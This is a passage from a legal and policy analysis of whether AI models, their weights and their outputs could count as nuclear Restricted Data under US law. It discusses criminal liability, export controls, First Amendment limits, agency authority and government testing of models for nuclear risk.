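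Under the literal reading, testing whether a model can produce RD can also create RD, because a developer can find out only by trying to make the model do so. A developer that tests its model is therefore in a worse legal position than a less careful one that doesn't, unless people with clearances run the test on approved computers.

Zhang and Henderson want the government to set "clear thresholds for when models trigger nuclear secret questions". Thresholds based on ability could help officials decide which models to examine, but they would not settle whether a model is Restricted Data, because a model could exceed every threshold without having produced any secrets.

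### The parallel with export rules

American export controls on military technology raise a similar question. They restrict "technical data", broadly meaning information needed to design, make or operate items on a published list, but exclude information in the public domain. If a model in the United States works out something new about a listed item and includes it in an answer to a user abroad, the developer may have exported technical data even if no employee saw the answer.

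Mark and Scher describe how these rules led to a dispute in the 1990s over Snuffle, an encryption program that Daniel Bernstein wrote as an academic project. The government required a license because its list of munitions included encryption software.

A developer can more easily check an answer against export rules because the list is public. The company's lawyers don't need a clearance to read it, although they may need an engineer's help. The rules also generally restrict the transfer of information to foreigners, not its creation. An unread log on an American server would not normally be an export, although under the born secret reading it could already contain RD. Showing the log to a foreign employee could be an export, even in the same building.

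## What the law forbids and what it would require of a developer

A developer can hold Restricted Data (RD) without breaking the criminal law. Information is RD because of its subject, but the criminal provisions of the Atomic Energy Act punish particular acts, such as passing RD to someone else, and require proof of what the person intended, knew or had reason to believe. None of the provisions on RD makes it a crime simply to create the information, so nobody commits an offense when an AI agent works out RD in a temporary file and deletes it.

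The Act also punishes attempts, so someone who questions a model on behalf of a foreign weapons program may be guilty even if the model refuses to answer.

A bill before Congress would count a model's "generation of restricted data" as an "AI nuclear incident", according to KSL's *Can we keep AI from risking national security?* (2026). Current law sets no criminal penalty for that event.

### The offenses and the injunction power

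Sections 2274 to 2277 of title 42 of the U.S. Code list the offenses. Section 2280 lets the government ask a court for an injunction to stop a violation.

| Section | Who it covers | What the government must prove | Maximum penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2274(a), communication | Anyone with possession of RD, access to it or control over it | The person communicated RD, or tried or conspired to, with intent to injure the United States or help a foreign nation | Life in prison and a $100,000 fine |
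| 2274(b), communication | The same people | The same act, with "reason to believe" the data will be used to injure the United States or help a foreign nation | Ten years in prison and a $50,000 fine |
| 2275, receipt | Anyone | The person acquired RD, or tried or conspired to, with intent to injure the United States or help a foreign nation | Life in prison and a $100,000 fine |
| 2276, tampering | Anyone | With the same intent, the person removed, hid, altered or destroyed RD material used in certain nuclear work, mostly federal | Life in prison and a $20,000 fine |
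| 2277, disclosure by insiders | Present and former federal employees, service members, contractors, licensees and their staff, and anyone who conspires | The person knowingly gave RD to someone unauthorized, and knew or had reason to believe both that it was RD and that the recipient was unauthorized | A $12,500 fine |
| 2280, injunctions | Anyone | The person has violated the Act, or a rule or order under it, or is about to | None, but a court can punish disobedience |

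The fines look small for a large AI company, even though a general federal sentencing law, 18 U.S.C. 3571, lets courts fine a company up to $500,000 for a felony when the specific statute sets a lower figure. The prison terms matter more, because the employees who approved a release would serve them.

Section 2274 includes "model" in its list of things that can contain RD. Congress presumably meant physical models, since it wrote the section in 1954. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes a similar coincidence in American export rules, whose definition of technology has included "models" since at least 1996. Prosecutors would not need to rely on the word "model", because Section 2274 also lists "information".

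Section 2277 has the lightest penalty, but it requires no proof of intended or expected harm. It also covers contractors of any federal agency, not only of the Department of Energy (DOE), and does not state that the RD must have come from the government work. An AI company that sells a chatbot to a civilian agency, and its staff, could therefore be insiders under this section. The company in the earlier example falls outside it because it has no government contract, but many of the largest developers have one. They would violate the section only if they knew, or had reason to believe, that a particular answer was RD.

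Only the Attorney General can bring a case under the Act, so DOE, state governments and competitors cannot. The FBI must investigate every suspected criminal violation. Prosecutors generally have ten years to bring charges for the offenses in sections 2274 to 2276 of the U.S. Code.

The government may find it easier to get an injunction than a conviction. Section 2280 covers violations of DOE's regulations as well as the Act itself, and some regulations apply regardless of a person's state of mind. The government could try to use one of these, the rule requiring DOE review before public release, against a developer about to publish weights.

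### Serving a closed model

Suppose a company's closed model gives a user an answer that matches a secret. The company controls the servers that sent the answer, so a prosecutor could plausibly argue that the company communicated it. It would be much harder to prove that the company had "reason to believe such data will be utilized" to cause injury or help a foreign nation, because the answer is one among millions, no employee has read it, and most people who ask about nuclear weapons are probably curious or doing homework.

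It is less clear whether the company must also know, or have reason to know, that the answer is RD. Section 2277, which covers insiders, expressly includes this requirement, but section 2274 does not mention it. A prosecutor could argue that Congress left it out on purpose. However, it is hard to have reason to believe anything about how data will be used without knowing that the data exist. In *Gorin v. United States* (1941), the Supreme Court read similar words in the Espionage Act as requiring bad faith. Judge Warren's more objective reading in the *Progressive* case is less favorable to developers, but the editors in that case had read the article.

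A company might also communicate RD by giving users access to a model whose weights contain it, even if the model never reveals it. Export law raises a similar question. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that someone who queries a closed model does not receive its technology, because they never see the weights or source code. The essay also discusses law professor Alan Rozenshtein's suggestion that individual outputs might count as controlled technology.

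Applied to the Atomic Energy Act, this reasoning suggests that a closed developer communicates RD only when its model gives an answer containing it. A prosecutor would then have to prove the company's state of mind about particular answers. The argument for treating access as disclosure is stronger if users can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the replies. But the essay points out that theoretical or potential access does not count as a release under the export rules, and the same rule seems sensible for RD.

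### Publishing and hosting weights

A developer that publishes weights faces more legal risk if the weights contain a secret. Particular people decide to publish them on a particular day, and anyone, including a foreign government, can then download them. The Act refers to an advantage to "any foreign nation", so prosecutors would not have to show that the nation was hostile. In *Gorin*, the Supreme Court held that similar words in the Espionage Act made no distinction between friend and enemy.

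The developer still needs some reason to believe that the weights contain something harmful. A general sense that the model is good at physics should not be enough. But if the company's testers got the model to repeat a leaked weapons document, and an official told the company the document was secret, publishing the weights would be much like publishing the document.

An injunction is useful mainly before publication, but the developer can still be prosecuted for up to ten years afterwards. Researchers may discover a great deal about what the weights contain during that time, but a court should judge the developer by what it knew when it published them.

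A website that hosts model weights controls the file and sends a copy to everyone who downloads it, so it can also "transmit" RD. The host usually knows less about the model than the developer does, because it did not train or test it. It would probably have no reason to expect harm until someone gave it a specific warning. After that, Section 230 of the Communications Act, which protects websites from much of the liability for what users post, would not shield the host from prosecution, because it does not limit federal criminal law.

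DOE might be reluctant to send such a warning, given its "no comment" policy, because a host that suddenly removed one model would draw attention to it. Copies on foreign sites would also stay online. Quietly asking the host to remove several models at once would reveal less, and the host could comply without anyone proving that the weights contained RD.

### Asking a model

A curious user faces less legal risk than the developer. Section 2275 makes it a crime to acquire RD only with intent to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. In the U.S. Code, the "reason to believe" standard for harm appears only in the section on communication, although Zhang and Henderson apply it to people who receive RD or tamper with it. A student who asks how a bomb works and happens to receive a secret has not committed the offense, even if the student should have realized that the answer was sensitive.

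The position changes if the user passes the answer on. Someone who posts it online has communicated it, and section 2274 would apply if that person had reason to believe it would help a foreign nation. The section could also apply to a researcher who publishes a model's alarming answer as a warning, because a court using Warren's reading might not treat the intention to prevent harm as a defense.

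A person with a clearance who types Restricted Data into a commercial chatbot could violate section 2277 before the model replies, because the company is not authorized to receive it. The company would then have the data in its logs without having asked for it.

The tampering offense, section 2276, would rarely affect a private service. A developer that deletes a worrying log normally does not intend to injure the country, and the log is not normally part of federal nuclear work. The offense better fits sabotage of a model that a weapons laboratory uses with Restricted Data, provided the weights count as one of the items the section lists, such as a document or an instrument.

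### Public warnings as evidence

AI developers often warn that their models could become dangerous. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic wrote that it believed "we are now substantially closer to such risks", referring to cyberattacks and to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Zhang and Henderson argue that the government could use such statements to show that a developer had "reason to believe" its model would cause harm.

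Their argument relies on Warren's opinion. As they read it, he more or less assumed the editors' state of mind once he found that the article could do harm. If the government showed that a model had connected nuclear concepts that nobody had published together, a court might likewise infer that the developer had reason to expect harm. This inference would be harder to rebut if the developer had publicly predicted the danger.

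The obvious reply is that section 2274 refers to "such data", meaning the Restricted Data the defendant communicated. A developer's warning that its models may one day help someone build a weapon does not show that the developer knew about a particular answer, let alone who would use it.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) warns that no safeguard in the industry is perfect and that somebody will probably find a way past most of the safeguards on the company's model Fable 5. This shows that Anthropic expected some failures, but it does not identify any nuclear information that the model would reveal. The statement also describes thousands of hours of testing and close monitoring of use, which a defense lawyer could cite as evidence that the company was trying to prevent harm.

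The reply is convincing for general warnings but gets weaker as a developer learns more. The developer's test reports might describe a dangerous answer in detail, or an official might tell it which subject to block. Zhang and Henderson write that DOE or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could subpoena a developer to evaluate its model's outputs. If officials could obtain internal reports too, those would be far better evidence than a blog post. A developer that deliberately avoided reading its test results could not count on ignorance as a defense.

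Treating public warnings as strong evidence would also discourage developers from publishing them. Zhang and Henderson are right that a prosecutor would probably quote such warnings. But their conclusion that there is a "high chance" of liability for outputs drawn from public sources seems too strong, because they give little weight to the need to prove a state of mind about particular data.

### Enforcement so far

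As far as is publicly known, the government has never charged an AI developer under these provisions, obtained an injunction against one, or formally notified one that its model or outputs were Restricted Data (RD). An investigation or a quiet request, however, might not become public. The nuclear-related testing of Anthropic's models that began in April 2024 was a partnership, according to Axios, not an enforcement action.

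The closest known case came under export law. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a notice that a particular company needs a license for something it could previously do without one. The letter covered foreign nationals' access to the models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Officials were reportedly concerned about hacking, and Mayer Brown found that neither of the letter's two legal grounds relied on the Atomic Energy Act.

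Two weeks later, OpenAI restricted its new model GPT-5.6 Sol at the administration's request, without such a letter (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). The company said this kind of access process should not become the long-term default. If officials became worried about nuclear information in a model, they would probably start with a similar request, since a lawsuit could confirm that the information was correct.

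### If a model or its logs became RD

If DOE decided that a company's weights were RD, employees could not work with them until the government had investigated each one and determined, in the words of the U.S. Code, that access "will not endanger the common defense and security". Each employee would also need a reason to know the particular information. The company would have to move the weights to computers and buildings approved for RD, and could no longer use an ordinary rented data center.

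DOE ordinarily gives clearances only to American citizens, so most of the company's foreign staff would be unable to work on the model. This would be stricter than the Commerce letter, which did not restrict permanent residents.

The Department of Energy (DOE) would control who else could have access. Access permits like those of the centrifuge companies are for civilian uses, so they would not let a chatbot company keep serving a model that contained weapon designs. The permits are also rare. DOE's *Safeguarding of Restricted Data by Access Permittees* (2017) put the usual number of holders at between zero and five.

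The company's patent rights would depend on what it had invented. Section 151 of the Act bars patents on inventions useful solely in atomic weapons. It also requires inventors to report many nuclear inventions to the government within 180 days of realizing their use, unless they describe them in a patent application. A new training method would not become unpatentable merely because one model trained with it was Restricted Data. But if an agent designed a useful weapon component, the company could not patent it and might have to report it once someone recognized its use.

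An ordinary commercial service could not operate under these conditions, because every user who received Restricted Data (RD) would need a clearance and a need to know. If the model's weights were themselves RD, filtering its outputs would not be enough, because the company's engineers and the firms that ran its servers would still have access to the weights.

Anthropic's response to the Commerce letter shows how hard it is to follow even a restriction looser than the RD rules. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, and Anthropic announced the same day that it was disabling both models for all customers. According to Mayer Brown, the company explained that it could not block only foreign users at such short notice. On June 26, Commerce exempted some trusted partners, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5. Cybersecurity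 News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Commerce withdrew the remaining restrictions on June 30, after 18 days. With more time, Anthropic might have checked users' nationality and kept serving Americans, but under RD rules nearly all of those Americans would also have been ineligible.

Treating only certain logs as RD would be less disruptive. The company could keep selling the model if it blocked the model from discussing the subject and handed the logs to people with clearances. But staff without clearances use logs to detect misuse. Anthropic, for example, kept Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to study and stop attempts to get around the safeguards. If DOE treated all logs about a broad nuclear subject as RD, uncleared staff could no longer read them, and the company would find it harder to stop the model from revealing secrets.

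DOE would have good reason to address a particular output first rather than classify the whole model. It could ask the developer to stop the model from answering questions on a subject, or declassify information that was already widely known. Classifying the weights makes more sense when someone can reliably extract a serious secret from them and the developer has not yet published them.

### What outsiders would lose

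Independent researchers can now query a commercial model, compare it with others and publish what they find. If the model became RD, only people with clearances could study it, and DOE would have to review their findings before publication. Researchers without access could not check whether the model was as dangerous as officials believed, or whether the company's safeguards worked.

Anthropic was able to dispute the government's concerns about Fable 5 in public. It wrote that the government had given it only "verbal evidence" of a way around the safeguards, and that other public models could find the same software flaws. If the concerns had involved nuclear secrets, the company might have needed clearances to hear the evidence, and announcing that three other models gave the same answer would have told readers where to find Restricted Data.

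Courts would also have more difficulty with a similar letter that contained RD. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued over the Commerce letter on June 23, a week after Bloomberg had published the text. Lawyers elsewhere could read the letter and question its legal basis. A newspaper that printed a letter containing RD would risk prosecution. As in the *Progressive* case, the customer's lawyers would need clearances to see evidence that they could not explain to their client.

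The public already knows little about how the government reviews AI models. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says that private letters leave industry and the public "in the dark" about the threat. In Allen (2026), *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, the group Protect Democracy announced a lawsuit to obtain the framework that the White House could use to review advanced models. According to Conner (2026), *The Many Open Questions*, the administration had still not released it by mid-October. RD status would make such records harder to obtain, because the Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold information that another statute keeps secret.

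Some oversight would remain. Congressional committees responsible for nuclear energy can demand information from any government agency. Scientists at the weapons laboratories could test the model, though they work for the department that made the decision. The public would also learn from the Federal Register notice for private information that DOE had acted, whereas Commerce can send its letters privately.

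Outsiders are particularly useful for checking whether a supposed secret is already public, as the ACLU's researcher did at the Los Alamos library. A researcher would need to see a model's answer to know what to look for.

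## Constitutional and administrative limits on enforcement

As far as is publicly known, no court has ruled on an order to keep an AI model from the public because it contains nuclear information. The nearest precedent is the *Progressive* injunction, and courts have since decided cases about software, federal agencies' powers and, occasionally, chatbots. Judging by those cases, the government would have a fair chance of stopping a release if it could show that a model reliably outputs a particular serious secret, but would probably lose if it could show only that the model is good at physics.

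### Two kinds of prior restraint

The First Amendment forbids Congress to abridge "the freedom of speech", and judges are most suspicious of restrictions that apply before anyone has spoken. In their legal analysis, Mark and Scher distinguish classic prior restraints from administrative ones. A classic prior restraint forbids a particular publication, as Judge Warren's order against Morland's article did. An administrative prior restraint requires people to get permission first, as Maryland once did with films.

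A judge would also ask whether a rule depends on what the speech is about.

| Restriction | Example | What the government must show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Classic prior restraint | An injunction against publishing one model's weights | Disclosure will surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage |
| Licensing scheme | A rule that developers need approval before any release | Clear standards, a prompt decision, access to a court, and good reasons for a refusal |
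| Rule based on content | A ban on answers about weapon design | The rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest (strict scrutiny) |
| Content-neutral rule | A security standard for all large models | The rule is substantially related to an important interest (intermediate scrutiny) |

The first test, which Mark and Scher treat as the Supreme Court's settled rule, comes from Justice Stewart's opinion in the Pentagon Papers case. Only one other justice joined that opinion, so another judge might phrase the test differently. The licensing test comes mainly from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case. A licensing scheme that depends on content may also have to pass strict scrutiny.

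If the government asked a court to stop a model's release under the Atomic Energy Act (42 U.S.C. § 2280), the order would be a classic prior restraint. DOE's rule that anyone holding matter that might contain Restricted Data (RD) must submit it for review before release works more like a license. For private developers, that rule looks weak under *Freedman* because it sets no deadline for decisions on private information, so a company could wait until its model was obsolete. The detailed standards are also in guides that the company cannot read. A judge might uphold the rule by applying it only to people who hold government material.

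Mark and Scher expect courts to be more likely to uphold licensing than outright bans. They conclude from *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) that a possible future harm can justify restricting a model. In that case, the Supreme Court let the government stop an American group from teaching law and conflict resolution to two designated terrorist organizations, without requiring proof that either was about to attack the United States.

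The comparison with *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* is weaker for open weights than has been suggested. The Court stressed that Americans could still speak independently about the two terrorist organizations in that case, and a developer that posts weights online is not working with anyone in particular. *Holder* would fit better if a company knowingly helped a foreign weapons program use its model.

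The government could also wait for publication and then prosecute, which avoids the tests for prior restraint, though the First Amendment still applies. Officials rarely do this, because a trial can confirm a secret or reveal more of it. Mark and Scher give the example of Ben-Ami Kadish, whom the government arrested in 2008 for passing documents to Israel. Some of the documents contained Restricted Data, but he was charged with espionage rather than under the Atomic Energy Act.

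### Code and weights as speech

A developer can rely on these tests only if the government is restricting speech. In their September 2025 text, Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms that train and run a model, because engineers write them and discuss them with each other. They think it probably does not protect weights. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark 2025), a summary page from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Scher works, calls the analysis "a starting point for future work, rather than the final word".

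The main precedent is the case of Daniel Bernstein, who wrote the encryption program Snuffle. The State Department refused him permission to share his paper about the program or its source code, the version programmers write and read. A district judge ruled that source code was speech, and thought the same of object code, the ones and zeros that the computer runs (Rozenshtein, 2024, *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*). In 1999, a Ninth Circuit panel also ruled for Bernstein, two to one, but only on source code. The majority noted that cryptographers use it to explain ideas to one another.

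Mark and Scher read the Ninth Circuit as refusing to protect object code, and they compare model weights to it, but Rozenshtein notes that the panel expressly left object code undecided. The full court then withdrew the panel's opinion to rehear the case, and by Rozenshtein's account the State Department settled before the rehearing. The opinion has no legal force, though other courts have often borrowed its reasoning.

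In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects encryption source code as a way of exchanging ideas about programming. It added that judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it. The following year, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, the Second Circuit accepted that the First Amendment applied to a program for unlocking copy-protected DVDs, but upheld an order against distributing it because the order targeted what the program did rather than what it expressed.

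Since then, people who argue that code is speech have often lost. Courts have upheld restrictions on files for 3D-printed guns. In 2008, a federal judge in Arizona refused to dismiss charges against an engineer accused of illegally exporting software that simulated a nuclear reactor.

Rozenshtein thinks weights are further from speech than any of this code, because even an expert learns nothing from a long list of weights without running the model or analyzing it with other software. He borrows fellow law professor Orin Kerr's argument that handing someone a padlock may be the best way to explain it, but that doesn't make padlocks speech. He allows that banning weights might infringe users' rights, just as banning a video game would, even though the game's file is object code. But most people use models on a company's servers and do not need the weights. *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and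 Nikolich, 2026) also argues against protecting weights as speech.

Paradis (2024) makes the best argument on the other side in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*. He points out that weights are data, not instructions, and that they represent writing somebody chose. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give very different answers from one trained on MSNBC. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated selecting and arranging other people's speech as expression, even when algorithms do the selecting. Paradis does not think it matters that people cannot read weights, because they cannot read the marks on a compact disc either. He would apply strict scrutiny to laws that target language models, though he accepts that the government could sometimes satisfy it.

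A compact disc reproduces one recording, while a model's weights can produce contradictory answers on almost any subject. Paradis acknowledges this difference but finds no rule that makes it decisive. He seems right that existing law does not require speech to be readable in its stored form. It is less clear that choosing trillions of words of training text is expressive in the way that choosing a newspaper's articles is.

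In a dispute over RD, each side's best argument would also help the other. To treat weights as RD, the government has to argue that they contain or reveal facts, which would make it hard to persuade a judge that they are only machinery. The more lenient approach in *Corley* would not fit well, because the government's real objection would be to what people could learn from the weights. If the developer argues that its weights preserve the writing in the training data, it helps to prove that they also preserve any secret in that writing. A judge would probably treat weights that had memorized a secret passage much like a document, and the government would have to meet one of the stricter First Amendment tests.

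### A model's answers

Mark and Scher have less doubt about outputs. They would treat what someone writes with a model as that person's speech, as if the person had used any other tool. They doubt that courts will treat a model as a speaker with rights of its own.

Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, argues that people have a right to read a chatbot's answers, just as they have a right to read a foreign government's magazine. The argument draws on *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), in which the Supreme Court relied on recipients' rights to strike down a law that made Americans ask the post office for foreign communist propaganda before it would deliver it. Salib would give outputs weaker protection, like that given to loudspeakers and other tools that help people speak.

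Judges have decided very little so far about how the First Amendment applies to AI. *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* (Lyons, 2026) reports that the first judge to consider whether a chatbot's output was speech, in a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, was "not prepared" to hold that it was, and that the case settled. xAI has raised a different First Amendment claim, against a California disclosure law. According to LawAI, a judge refused in March 2026 to block the law but thought xAI might still win.

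Another of Barthold's cases, *Smith v. California* (1959), may help AI developers more than *Lamont*. A Los Angeles bookseller had been convicted of possessing an obscene book under an ordinance that did not require proof that he knew the book's contents. The Supreme Court struck the ordinance down, even though it assumed the book had no constitutional protection. The Court reasoned that a bookseller facing that risk would stock only books he had inspected, and the public would lose access to lawful ones. An AI company is in a worse position, because it cannot inspect every answer in advance and would not recognize RD if it did. *Smith* therefore gives a court good reason to require proof of knowledge under section 2274, even though the section does not expressly mention knowledge.

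Even if a model's outputs were fully protected speech, the developer could still lose. Preventing the spread of nuclear weapons is about as compelling an interest as the government can have, so the dispute would mostly be about whether the order was narrowly tailored. An order to stop a model from answering questions on one subject would be much easier to defend than an order to withdraw the whole model, which most people use for other purposes.

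### Vagueness and public information

A criminal law is unconstitutionally vague if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, or if it lets officials enforce it arbitrarily. The definition of Restricted Data (RD) is weak on the first point, because a person without a clearance can't find out what is still secret. Judge Warren rejected this objection in United States v. Progressive (1979), but in that case DOE had told the magazine's editors which passages it considered RD. A developer that had received no warning would have a better chance with the same objection.

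A vagueness challenge to a charge under section 2274 would probably fail. In *Gorin*, the Supreme Court upheld similar wording in the Espionage Act because prosecutors had to prove bad faith, which protects people who stumble on a secret. DOE's rule about review before release doesn't require proof of bad faith, so it is more vulnerable to such a challenge. A specific warning from DOE would remove most of the vagueness problem, if the department were willing to give one.

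The Act's lack of an exception for public information creates a larger problem for the government. Export rules exempt software that is already widely available, which Harvard Law Review connects with First Amendment values, but under the Act a leaked secret remains RD. If the same facts are in libraries and other companies' models, an order against one developer limits speech while doing little to protect the secret. The government would find it hard to show that the order was narrowly tailored or that the release would cause immediate damage.

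The government's best reply is that a model can make an obscure fact much easier to find. A fact on an unnoticed page of an old website is less dangerous than the same fact in an answer to a plain question. This argument is reasonable, and Warren accepted a similar one in 1979, but the government would need evidence for it, such as a test of whether people can find the fact with a search engine or another model. A judge might also ask why officials had left similar models alone. The digital rights group EFF made that complaint about the June 2026 export order against Anthropic, since other models with similar hacking abilities faced only voluntary testing. EFF, which represented Bernstein, says it opposes restrictions on "non-classified software", so even this group may see RD as a harder case.

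DOE has not always gone to court over disputed information. Kenneth Ford, a physicist who worked on the hydrogen bomb in the early 1950s, submitted a memoir to the department for review, and DOE asked for extensive cuts. Ford argued that the material was already public, refused most of the cuts, and published *Building the H Bomb* in 2015. The government is not known to have taken any action against him.

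Ford should have been an easier legal target than Morland or an AI developer, because Section 2277 covers former insiders and does not require proof that they expected any harm. The government's restraint is good evidence that DOE does not try to enforce every secrecy claim it makes. It is weaker evidence that officials thought Ford was right. A lawsuit would have shown readers which passages mattered, and the 1979 Morland case may also have discouraged officials from suing.

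### Whether the Act already covers general-purpose models

If DOE announced that "all data" includes the weights of any model able to explain how a nuclear weapon works, a court would have to decide whether Congress gave DOE that power in 1954, even if the policy were constitutional. Two recent Supreme Court decisions make it harder for DOE to show that Congress did.

In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court held that the Environmental Protection Agency could not use general language in the Clean Air Act to push power companies away from coal. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to decide a matter of great economic or political importance. Mark and Scher have "no doubt" that a licensing scheme for AI models would raise such a question. They note that private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024 and find no agency with the power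 to restrict models in general. The law firm MBHB's *Constitutional Collision* similarly predicts that judges will be skeptical when an agency applies a very old statute to recent AI tools.

*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended the rule that courts should accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Judges now decide for themselves what the statute means, though an agency's view can still persuade them, especially if the agency has reasoned carefully and been consistent. The Supreme Court has since used the decision to stress what a statute's words meant to the public when Congress passed it, according to *A New Age Dawns on First Street* (2026), an article published by the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a critic of agency power.

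DOE would have trouble on both counts. In 1954, most readers would have taken "data" about weapon design to mean facts, drawings and measurements, not a machine's general ability to work things out. DOE has also been inconsistent. Its rules have moved away from the born secret reading, and a court would give little weight to a sudden reversal.

*Loper Bright* also carries a risk for developers, because judges can reject DOE's narrow readings as well as its broad ones. A judge who agreed with Quist that the Act itself makes information secret could conclude that DOE had no power to require a signature first. A developer could reply that the government must follow its own regulations until it changes them. This defense is usually good, but it depends on a regulation that DOE has recently considered letting expire.

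The government would probably argue that the major questions doctrine should not apply to national security. The Supreme Court has not adopted that exception. In February 2026 it struck down tariffs that President Trump had imposed under an emergency-powers law, and three of the six justices in the majority relied partly on the doctrine.

The Department of Energy (DOE) would have a much stronger legal case against a model that reveals a particular secret than against capable models in general. Congress created the Restricted Data (RD) category to control information about weapon design, and a model file from which anyone can extract a secret description of a warhead fits the statute's text well. Acting against that file would not mean regulating the AI industry. DOE therefore probably needs new legislation to treat capable general-purpose models as RD, but not to act against a model that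 demonstrably reproduces RD.

Officials could also use export controls instead of the Atomic Energy Act. Just Security explains that the Commerce Department can send an "is-informed" letter about any activity that may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the June 2026 order as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Rozenshtein thought the order's legal basis was plausible for the model's weights but much less clear for remote use. In January, the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members doubted whether existing law covered it.

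Commerce withdrew the order only a week after Legion LegalTech filed its lawsuit, reported by The Next Web (2026), so the courts had little time to settle the question. Steptoe, a law firm, reports that Anthropic had agreed to coordinate future launches with the government and report malicious use. The government thus gained considerable influence over later models without having to defend its reading of the law. In July, two members of Congress proposed giving the Department of Homeland Security explicit power to order dangerous models shut down, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

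Whichever law the government used, the developer could demand a fair procedure. Mark and Scher explain that a fair procedure normally means notice, a hearing and an impartial decision maker before the government takes away something a company is entitled to. A developer with a finished model and paying customers has a stronger claim than one that is still planning. Courts let the government act before a hearing in emergencies, for example to seize diseased food, and a judge would probably let officials block the release of a serious nuclear secret first and hold the hearing afterwards. The developer might then have to argue its case without seeing the evidence, unless its lawyers had security clearances.

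### Making AI research born secret

Some proposals would apply the Act's approach to AI research, so that certain discoveries about how to build more capable models would be secret from the moment someone made them. In a December 2024 podcast interview, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen said that Biden administration officials had raised this idea at a meeting with him earlier that year. By his account, they told him that the government had taken whole areas of physics out of open research during the Cold War and could do the same to the mathematics behind AI.

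Andreessen did not name the officials, and his recollection does not show that anyone was drafting such a policy. The administration's published position was much milder. In July 2024, the Commerce Department recommended monitoring open-weight models instead of restricting them. His account also exaggerates the history. The government kept a great deal of work on weapons and nuclear materials secret, but universities continued to teach and publish basic nuclear physics, and the 1954 Act directed the Atomic Energy Commission to encourage this.

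Mark and Scher treat the Atomic Energy Act as a ready model for keeping AI research secret, but they say Congress would have to pass a new law. The Act's definition of Restricted Data covers weapons, special nuclear material and nuclear energy, so it doesn't include better ways to train a chatbot. They also reject the Defense Production Act as a legal basis, though President Biden used it in 2023 to require reports from AI developers. Congress wrote that law to secure supplies for national defense, not to keep research from the public.

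A new law would still face First Amendment challenges, and Mark and Scher expect restricting research papers to be harder than licensing models. A research paper is plainly speech, especially when it comes from a university. To block one in court, the government would have to meet the test for a classic prior restraint. In 1979 it could at least point to what hydrogen bombs had done in tests. In September 2025, Mark and Scher saw no comparable evidence that AI could cause such destruction. The evidence of danger has grown since then, and in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed what it called an "unprecedented" cyber incident involving two of its models. But that kind of incident is evidence of what a finished model can do. The government would have to show that publishing a particular paper would surely cause immediate damage, even though someone would still have to build and train a model using the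 paper's method.

Mark and Scher advise Congress to avoid blanket bans and cover only research that poses a proven, immediate danger. Such a law would be easier to defend in court, but it would give up much of what makes the born secret approach distinctive. Restricted Data is secret because of its subject, before anyone has assessed the risk. Under the narrower law, an official would have to examine each discovery, which is closer to ordinary classification.

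Keeping the rules current would also be difficult. White House review of a major regulation can take up to 90 days before the public comments on it and another 90 days afterwards. Approval to collect information from developers can add up to 208 days, by Mark and Scher's count. They want Congress to exempt AI rules from much of this process. Faster rulemaking would suit the pace of the research, but it would give researchers less chance to object before officials made their work secret.

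The nuclear precedent also depended on physical barriers. Someone who learned a secret about weapon design still needed plutonium or enriched uranium, which governments could guard. Mark and Scher acknowledge that AI researchers can share their methods, and begin using some of them, on personal computers. Training the largest models still takes a great deal of expensive hardware, so a government could control the hardware more easily than the mathematics.

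## How the Department of Energy and NNSA test and safeguard AI models

The Department of Energy (DOE) has so far dealt with commercial AI models mainly by testing them with their developers' agreement, not by claiming that they are Restricted Data (RD). The testers come from DOE's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) and, unlike staff at an ordinary AI company, can check a model's answers against the actual secrets.

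### The 2024 instruction to build nuclear tests

President Biden made this testing official policy in October 2024 with the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (NSM-25). The memorandum put the Commerce Department in charge of voluntary, unclassified safety tests of the most capable models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, but assigned the assessment of nuclear risk to DOE.

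NNSA had 120 days to "seek to develop" a way to quickly test whether models could create or worsen nuclear and radiological risks. Its facilities had to run both classified and unclassified tests, "including using restricted data". Biden also wanted automated tests, an interface for human red-teaming, and secure ways to bring in models from companies, government and developers that publish their weights.

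NNSA was to finish a first evaluation within 30 days of receiving a model. Testers would try the model as received and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning or other changes that might make it more capable. Testing modified versions is especially useful for open-weight models because users can fine-tune them too.

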